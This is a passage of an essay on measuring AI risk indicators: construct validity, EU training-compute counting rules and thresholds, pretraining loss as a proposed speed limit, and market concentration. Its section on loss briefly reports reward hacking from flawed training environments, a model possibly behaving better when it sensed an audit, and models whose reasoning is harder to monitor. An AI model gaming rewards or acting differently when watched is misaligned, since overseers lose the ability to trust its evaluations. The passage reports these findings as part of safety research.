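# Measuring abstract AI risk indicators: competitiveness, interconnectivity and structural change compared with compute

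## What it takes to measure an abstract risk indicator

A risk indicator is an observable quantity that people treat as a sign of danger. Doctors watch blood pressure, and bank supervisors watch how much capital a bank holds against its loans. In AI, the best-established indicator is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Research on how complex systems fail points to other indicators: how strongly a system's parts compete, how tightly they connect, and whether the system's structure is changing. Some researchers think these matter for AI too, but they have not agreed on how to measure them.

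Engineers with the records of the same training run can apply roughly the same counting rule and get roughly the same figure for its compute, in FLOP (floating-point operations). There is less agreement on what to count when measuring how "interconnected" AI systems are. One analyst might count supply contracts between companies and another might count software agents that exchange messages, without either making a mistake.

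In *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) report that training compute grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. They also call the level of interconnectedness between AI systems and other systems a central factor in assessing how failures might spread, but they offer no unit for measuring it and leave setting thresholds to future work.

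Social scientists have long had to measure abstract properties, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their vocabulary to computer science. A construct is an abstract property, such as socioeconomic status, that researchers cannot observe directly. They infer it from indicators, which are observable quantities like income or years of schooling. Operationalisation means writing the definition and the procedure that turn the construct into a measured quantity. A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because it is easier to obtain. In the paper's example from American healthcare, statistical models choose patients for programmes meant to give extra care to those with the greatest needs. Many of these models use the cost of past care as a proxy for need. Someone who is very ill but has poor access to doctors will have low past costs, and so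 gets a low score.

Interconnectivity is clearly a construct. Compute is more like height, which most people think of as something you read off a ruler, although even measuring height requires decisions about shoes, hair and wheelchairs. Compute also becomes a proxy when people use it as a sign of how capable or dangerous a model is.

### From an idea to a number

In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) set out four levels between an idea and a number: the background concept, the systematised concept, the instrument and the measurements. They wrote for political scientists, who have to score countries on things like democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the scheme to the evaluation of generative AI. Adcock and Collier call the whole third level "indicators", while Wallach and colleagues call the procedures "instruments" and use "indicators" only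 for the variables. Analysts of interconnectivity can disagree at each of these levels.

The background concept is the full range of things people might mean by a word, and for interconnectivity in AI that range is wide. Kolt and colleagues mean links between AI and infrastructure, similar to the way a power cut can take down the internet and so cause further power cuts. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) covers agents that act on one another and introduces "Agentology", a graphical language for drawing such systems. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, add agents that share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which developers build many products.

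The systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from that range, and the choice can determine the result of the measurement. Suppose a hundred AI agents all run on one foundation model and never exchange a message. Their interconnectivity is zero if the definition counts communication between agents, since none of the 4,950 possible pairs has a link, but it is at its maximum if the definition counts shared models, since one defect can reach all hundred. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that sharing a foundation model sets a minimum for the average loss in the worst cases. In their mathematical model, this minimum does not change however many agents join.

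Suppose both analysts agree that two companies have a link if one supplies the other with AI models, chips or computing power. They still need an instrument, meaning a procedure for producing the figures. One analyst reads press releases and stock-exchange filings, and the other sends the companies a questionnaire. Each instrument also needs rules for cases the definition leaves open. For example, a company may download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, without signing a contract with the supplier. Another may rent chips through a reseller, so that its contract is with an intermediary.

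The measurements depend on the instrument. Ten companies make 45 possible pairs. If we find 9 links in the press releases and 27 with the questionnaire, the same ten companies are 20 per cent connected by the first measure and 60 per cent by the second. Results from a single instrument also depend on which companies we choose. If we add ten start-ups that each buy from one of the original firms, the 20 per cent drops to 10 (19 links among 190 pairs), although every old link is still in place. Wallach and colleagues note that the choice of population and sample traditionally falls outside the four levels, because many social scientists start from a dataset that already exists. People who measure AI usually don't have one.

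Separating the levels helps show what a disagreement is about. If one analyst counts contracts and another counts shared models, better data will not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about the definition. Adcock and Collier would have them debate the definition separately and judge each number only against the definition its analyst chose. Wallach and colleagues add a practical reason to separate the levels, which is that regulators, users and people affected by a system can debate a definition, but few of them can debate a classifier's code.

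AI researchers often skip this stage. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, define a stereotype loosely and leave paid annotators to decide, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation counts. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition or none, and the developers of slightly under half reported no evidence or rationale that the test measured what they said it did. Measurements of the AI industry's interconnectivity are harder to check, because researchers can rerun a language model but cannot recreate the industry as it was at an earlier date.

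### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements agree. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching ability is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, which suggests that the model is unreliable.

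This check assumes that the construct itself has not changed, but over a year in the AI industry it may well have. A swing in an interconnectivity score could come from a poor instrument or from a real wave of new contracts. Independent coding avoids this problem because two people read the same filings under the same rules. If they record different links, the rules or the readers are at fault. Jacobs and Wallach leave independent coding out of their account because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods, but it is probably the first check to run on a list of links that people compile by hand.

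A measurement can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a measurement measures the construct it is said to measure. Several kinds of evidence are relevant to judging it.

Evidence about content shows whether a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Political scientists found that several democracy scores counted only men's suffrage, although the definitions behind them called for universal suffrage. A count of contracts that leaves out freely downloaded models has a similar gap.

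Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low effectiveness score despite excellent reviews from the school's principal, colleagues and parents, and that disagreement is evidence against the score. But measures can also agree because they share an error. Models that predict reoffending and treat arrests as crimes will tend to agree with one another for this reason. Two interconnectivity scores compiled from the same press releases would likewise tend to agree and share any errors in those releases.

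Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not simply track something else. Wallach and colleagues cite mathematical reasoning tests on which models' scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in the training data, which should be unrelated to reasoning. Similarly, if an interconnectivity score rises only because there are more companies, it measures the industry's size rather than its interconnectivity.

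Predictive evidence shows that a measure can forecast something outside itself. The cost-based healthcare models failed this test. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, because they had not had equal access to care. A fair test of an interconnectivity score would be whether it forecasts how many companies stop working when one supplier does. That test requires a record of failures, and the record of severe AI failures is short.

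The choice of outcome in such a test also matters. A link count might predict how far an outage spreads, and so be a valid measure of interconnectivity, yet have no bearing on whether AI causes a catastrophe. Whether a quantity can be measured is a separate question from whether it bears on risk.

### What the three constructs mean

In ecology, populations compete when the growth of one holds back the growth of another, usually because both need something scarce, such as food, light or space. Competitiveness is the strength of that effect. An extra rival may slow a population's growth almost as much as an extra member of its own kind would, or hardly at all. Applying this idea to AI requires deciding who the rivals are and what grows, two things ecologists can usually take for granted. The rivals could be AI companies competing for customers, chips and staff; states competing for military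 advantage; or AI systems, which may compete for users or tasks.

Writers on AI risk tend to include danger in their definition of competition. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of AI risks, defines "competitive dynamics" as a race among developers or state-like actors that increases the risk of their releasing unsafe systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used the same wording. This definition is fine for naming a hazard that experts will rank, but it would be circular as the definition for a measurement, because nobody could then find that a strongly competitive industry was safe.

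Interconnectivity covers how many links join the parts of a system and how strongly a change in one part affects the others. In a food web, the links run between predators and their prey, and a web may have many weak links or a few strong ones. Researchers who study complex systems care about links because damage spreads along them. Kolt and colleagues think AI is especially exposed because so many products rest on a few foundation models, so a minor defect in one model can appear in many settings at once and make failures correlated. They expect more interconnection to mean more vulnerability, but an analyst can count the links without accepting that hypothesis.

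Structural change is a lasting change in the relationships that govern a system. A fish population that shrinks in a hard winter and recovers by summer has not undergone structural change. But if a new predator settles in the lake, it changes the relationship between food supply and fish numbers from then on, and old records no longer predict the population well. Structural change can also be sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) refers to catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how a slow drift in some condition can cause a sudden jump. Kolt and colleagues compare the abrupt appearance of new abilities in AI models to water freezing. This makes measurement difficult because the figures may barely move for most of the time that the conditions are shifting.

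Like other complex systems, AI systems and their surroundings have feedback loops (the output of one model ends up in the training data of the next), nonlinear growth, and failures that can spread. This resemblance is a reason to look for the same warning signs in AI, but it does not show that a measure that works for lakes or power grids will work for AI companies.

### Structural risk

Structural risk is the idea that most directly links the three constructs to AI safety. It refers to harm that arises from how AI reshapes its surroundings, rather than from a single fault or act of misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced it in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because they found the usual division into accidents and misuse too narrow. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) distinguishes the three categories: in an accident, the system does not work as intended; in misuse, the operator means to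 cause harm; and in structural harm, the system works as intended and the operator means no harm, but harm still follows.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as designed, but on one prominent reading their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to bring on a war that many of those governments saw as defensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. They also compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The comparison rests on a rough test, which is that a risk is structural if changing the behaviour of any single person or company would leave it about the same.

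The environment around an AI system can also shape the system. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Competition seems to have made the car more dangerous, but part of the pressure came from inside the company, and a count of rival firms would not measure that part.

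Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, places structural risk within complex-systems research and sorts it into three groups: social structures that make AI more hazardous, AI systems that damage social structures, and feedback loops in which each worsens the other. In an arms race, for example, distrust speeds up deployment and deployment increases distrust. Kilian also reports that some researchers regard most AI risks as fundamentally structural, which makes the category hard to measure. Most real harms mix malice, incompetence and bad incentives, so classifying a case as structural because it is mostly about incentives requires a definition of "mostly", which is hard to provide. Kilian's own research agenda relies on scenarios, simulation and foresight exercises, which can show how a feedback loop might develop but do not measure how strong structural pressure is today.

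The concept does explain why anyone would want the abstract indicators. If the danger lies in the slope, tests of individual models will miss it.

### Real attributes or useful summaries

People who measure constructs disagree about what they are doing. On one view, the construct is a real attribute of the world and the indicators reflect it. Contract counts and outage records would then reflect interconnectivity in the way that a series of slightly wrong ruler readings reflects a person's height. Statisticians represent such an attribute as a latent variable, a quantity inferred from several observed ones. Support for the claim that the indicators reflect a real attribute has to come from a pattern of relationships, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called a nomological network. Dell and Rambachan (2026) recall this classic account in *The Measurement Revolution?* Theory implies what the construct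 should go along with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be, and researchers check the measure against all of these expectations together.

On the other view, a construct is a summary that people design for a purpose. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish representational measurement, as with height, from pragmatic measurement, which captures particular aspects of a phenomenon for particular uses. They class the measurement of socioeconomic status as pragmatic. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that what AI is depends on how people choose to measure it. Perrier still distinguishes hardware quantities such as compute, which suit metrology (the science of physical units and standards), from behaviour such as scheming, which calls for methods closer to those of psychological testing.

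The two views have different implications when measures disagree. Suppose contracts between AI companies multiply in the same year that the companies spread their products over a wider range of models, so that one measure of interconnectivity rises while another falls. Someone who thinks interconnectivity is one real attribute has to say which measure is wrong or concede that there are two attributes. Someone who treats it as a summary can keep both measures, one for tracing supply failures and the other for tracing shared defects, but can also pick whichever gives the welcome answer. Dell and Rambachan think this temptation is growing, because AI models can now easily produce many versions of a measure, and different versions may support different conclusions. They deny that this makes measurement subjective, and they recommend stating the aim in advance and validating the measure against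 explicit, observable criteria. Theories of AI risk are not strong, so another of their warnings applies here too, that when the theory is weak, a failed check may discredit the theory rather than the measure.

For competitiveness, interconnectivity and structural change in AI, it seems safer to start by treating each indicator as a summary of separate observations. Individual contracts and shared models are real, but it will remain doubtful that a single total can represent them all until independent measures are found to rise and fall together.

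### Four questions for each case

On either view, a reader can learn most of what they need to know about a proposed number by asking four questions, which apply to compute as much as to constructs that are harder to measure.

1. **What does the analyst count?** The answer should name a thing and a rule, such as pairs of companies with a supply contract, so that someone else could repeat the count.
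2. **What does the analyst have to assume?** Every step from the construct to the figure adds assumptions: that contracts stand for dependence, say, or that all links weigh the same.
3. **Who holds the data?** Some counts need only public documents. Others depend on records that companies keep to themselves, and then outsiders can neither make the measurement nor check it.
4. **Against what outcome has anyone tested the number?** Agreement with another measure of the same construct supports its validity. To support its use as a sign of danger, it has to forecast actual failures or harm.

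## Training compute: how it is counted and what the count leaves out

Training compute gives clearer answers to these four questions than the other indicators do. Regulators have published rules for counting the operations, but the total still depends on which operations one chooses to count, and developers hold most of the records. It is less clear that the total is a good indicator of danger, and figures that Anthropic released in December 2026 have weakened the case that it is.

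The European Union's rules for counting training compute are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission wrote the guidelines to help companies work out whether their models fall under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Two ways to count operations

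A company can start from its hardware, using the formula

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs), and L is how long they run, in seconds. H is the peak number of operations one chip can perform per second. U is utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips reach. It is always below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

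The Commission works through examples based on real but unnamed models. Model H is a language model with 1 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developer reported 370,000 GPU hours on H100 chips, or 1.33 billion GPU-seconds, and this figure replaces N × L. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation. Multiplying the three figures gives about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10²³.

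The other method starts from the model's architecture:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. D counts a token each time it is used in training. For example, the developer of the Commission's Model G had 61 billion tokens and used each one 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, using each parameter in 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction. This requires two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the signals that pass between the model's layers. Each set takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4.

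Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are not dense. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times the more accurate figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ that comes from using only the 37 billion.

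The hardware method can also produce wrong figures, as it probably does for Model H. Under the architecture formula, a model with 1 billion parameters would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, while the largest figure among the Commission's other examples is 36 trillion. The chips may have run well below half their peak speed, or the GPU hours may include work other than training. In either case, the official figure could easily be three times too high.

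Few developers publish enough to run both calculations on one model, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, its technical paper, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so the architecture formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model card gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, the hardware calculation gives 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 45 per cent more. But Meta reported actual utilisation of between 38 and 43 per cent. At 41 per cent, the hardware total falls to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the gap to 19 per cent.

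The Commission accepts any method if the company judges its estimate to be accurate to within 30 per cent. The two Llama figures agree within that margin if we use Meta's measured utilisation, but fall just outside it if we assume 50 per cent. So compute estimates are fairly reliable when the developer shares its records, and rather less so when an outsider has to guess one of the inputs.

### Which operations belong to a model

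Both formulas need a rule about where a model's training begins and ends, and the Commission has two. A company counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters when deciding whether the model is general-purpose. To decide whether the model poses systemic risk, the company counts cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

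The cumulative total includes the compute used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and for generating synthetic data, which is training material generated by an AI model. If a company generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. It does not have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

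The Commission's count of training compute leaves out safety evaluations, failed experiments and research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. It also excludes auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers during training, and the training of the parent model in distillation, where developers train a smaller model to imitate the parent.

Each rule has a reason, but the rules aren't entirely consistent. Ninety discarded samples and a failed experiment both helped to produce a better model, but only the samples count. Leaving out the parent model's compute avoids counting the same training again for every small model distilled from it, but it also means that a small model can gain much of a large one's ability while its official total stays low.

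A model's compute total depends on the counting rule. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and does some other work along the way. The table shows the total, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, under the Commission's cumulative rule and under a rule that counts all the compute the company used for development.

| Work | Commission's cumulative rule | All development work |
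|---|---|---|
| Training on 12 trillion tokens | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Private synthetic data, mostly discarded | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Training the parent model | not counted | 20.0 |
| Failed experiments | not counted | 4.0 |
| Evaluations | not counted | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **8.8** | **33.0** |

The model's training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP under one rule and more than three times that threshold under the other. If the company published its synthetic data, the official total would drop to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP without any change to the model. Because of the 30 per cent margin, a company that reports 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 11.4 × 10²⁴, which is above the threshold.

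What counts as one operation is also a convention. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, although an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. An estimate of training compute based only on GPU hours could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

### What the thresholds do

Under the guidelines, a model is presumed to be a general-purpose AI model if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. This criterion is only indicative. For example, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models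 are exempt from some of these duties.

The Commission chose 10²³ because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with about 1 billion parameters on a large amount of data. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³, almost a factor of nine. Model A has the most parameters of the eight but used the least compute, which puts it below the threshold. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in its public consultation, but raised it after deciding that some of its original examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models it wanted to cover.

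The threshold of 10²⁵ is in the AI Act itself. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk, meaning dangers specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, including its number of users.

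Both thresholds can change. The Act calls for updates to the 10²⁵ threshold as technology develops, and the European Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines. As of May 2026, its web page for them listed no amendment. In the United States, laws in California and New York use a higher threshold of 10²⁶.

### Why compute appeals to regulators

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, bases its case for compute on four properties. Compute has historically correlated with capability. A developer can estimate it before training starts and knows it before release, whereas capability tests require a trained model. Outsiders can check it without seeing a developer's trade secrets, for instance by asking a cloud company how many chips the developer used. It also correlates with cost, so rules based on it fall mainly on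 companies that can afford to follow them.

The most valuable of these properties is probably that compute is known before release, since a count of users or accidents comes too late to prevent the first serious accident. The third property is still mostly a possibility. Laboratories usually keep their compute secret for competitive reasons, and a cloud company's records show how long its chips ran but not which operations were failed experiments. An auditor would need to know both under the Commission's rules.

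### From operations to capability

The argument for treating compute as a sign of danger starts with research on "scaling laws", which found that models' errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as developers use more compute. Better prediction went along with better performance on useful tasks. More capable models can do more damage, either because people misuse them or because the models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

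Algorithmic progress makes training compute a weaker predictor of what a model can do. Better data, architectures and training methods let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could be replaced in three years by an equally dangerous one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is half the EU threshold.

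The two models from earlier show how large the effect can be. Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much compute to pretrain as DeepSeek-V3. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks, gives Llama 127.7 points and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 136.5. Their confidence intervals do not overlap. The DeepSeek version is eight months newer and was trained with later methods, so its higher score is what one would expect if algorithms matter this much.

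The AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to improve a model before deployment, but not the compute the finished model uses to answer questions, called inference-time compute (or test-time compute). Developers can get better answers by letting the model compute for longer on each question, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or trying a problem many times. Erben and colleagues list this among the developments that have weakened the correlation between compute and capability, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as their example.

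The invented model with 100 billion parameters needs only a forward pass to produce a token, which takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A 500-token answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, and a 50,000-token answer takes 10¹⁶ FLOP. The long answer may solve a problem that the short one can't, but the model's official training compute is 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in both cases. Regulators couldn't fix this by adding inference to the total, because even a million of the long answers would add only 10²² FLOP, about a thousandth of the training compute.

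In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan is also lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper that the Commission cites for the 6 × P × D formula. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

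This is a problem for a 10²⁶ threshold, although "most" allows for exceptions. In a discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's very largest models exceeding the threshold. The post itself reports that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the number is not low because it leaves out the later stages of training.

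The disclosure also shows how poorly outsiders can measure compute without a developer's help. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks was not talking about Claude specifically, and other companies may well use that much. But an outsider who applied his figure to most of the 2026 Claude models would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten, a far larger error than any difference between the two formulas' results.

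### Pretraining loss as an alternative

If better algorithms now account for much of the progress in AI, one option is to measure how well a model predicts text instead of how many operations its training took. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss for this. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss is log 4 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

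Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers agree on common loss limits, and not train a model past a given limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss is useful for this purpose because a better algorithm lowers it even if compute stays the same. It also does not saturate as benchmarks do once models answer every question correctly, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they reward a model for good answers and actions.

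*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast. OpenAI's scores on capability indices did not speed up nearly as much, so a given drop in loss does not seem to correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

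Anthropic responded with its own loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table takes the figures in Kaplan's article from 机器之心's detailed Chinese report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's index.

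| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses can be compared only within a company. At OpenAI, o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Epoch AI's public index also ranks o3 above GPT-4.5, so the result is probably not a quirk of Anthropic's scoring.

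Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap on loss would slow progress in open-weight reasoning models. With loss held constant, their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (the 95 per cent interval runs from 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading laboratories, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, and the estimate comes from a period when nobody had a cap to work around.

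Kaplan's next objection is that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, because customers don't pay for a low loss. A developer could change how it winds down the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or train partly towards another objective, and still have an equally capable product. Making a capability score look worse is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie.

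*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −log 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test data makes its loss infinite. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to catch. It may not always be clear what counts as a trick, since a company can have good reasons to change its training objective.

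Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them assigns rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits this is weak evidence. There are only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better for the auditors.

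However, OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites a related point from Anthropic that laboratories could use the time under a cap to find better ways of training, then advance rapidly when it ended.

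Loss is also less standardised than compute. Mowshowitz notes that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI changed how its models divide text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is not clear that the published curve corrects for this. The test data come from OpenAI's own private code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared test set, and that this would solve much of the problem.

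Pachocki had already listed several of these difficulties, including progress outside pretraining and comparison between laboratories, and proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. Their positions are closer than the argument about loss suggests. Larsen and colleagues would accept even the simple version of a cap because an incomplete limit still gives some extra time. I think that is right, provided nobody mistakes it for a complete limit.

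### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that they never meant compute to measure danger. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Erben and colleagues advise against using a threshold to track a fixed level of capability over time, because algorithmic progress makes that increasingly hard. They would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for regulators to examine properly. Used this way, a threshold is like a cheap medical screening test, which can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as a better test follows.

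However, evaluating flagged models corrects only one of the two mistakes a compute filter can make. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the line pays for some unnecessary evaluations and can contest the classification. But a dangerous model that stays under the line may never be evaluated unless a regulator notices it some other way. McCandlish has said that relying on 10²⁶ alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. That is one case, and it comes from a company arguing for a change. Nobody seems to have tested systematically whether models above a compute threshold cause more harm than models below it.

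The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers in the United States, the figure used in the AI Act. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Sacks objects that a 10²⁵ threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give the best-funded laboratories an advantage. Anthropic seems to have anticipated this objection by limiting its proposal to large developers, but coverage then depends on company size as well as compute.

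Lowering the compute threshold would catch more models but still wouldn't rank them correctly by capability. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, which scores higher, used about a third of the threshold in pretraining alone. Choosing the top 10 or 20 models by compute has the same weakness, because it works only if the leading developers are about equally efficient. Regulators cannot check that from compute figures alone and would also have to test some of the models below the cutoff.

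## Market concentration as a measure of competitiveness

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to measure how unevenly firms share a market. It is even easier to calculate than training compute, and several economists have now calculated it for AI. The rivals here are companies, each trying to increase its market share. Economists have long disputed whether uneven shares mean weak competition. Whether strong competition makes AI more dangerous is a separate question, and market shares are a poor guide to it.

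### Shares and boundaries

The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 guidelines that US authorities use to judge mergers, defines the HHI as the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s is a firm's share in per cent. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A market with a single firm has an HHI of 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms has one close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest firm in the example has 40 per cent of the market but contributes more than half of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, which is 3.3 in this example.

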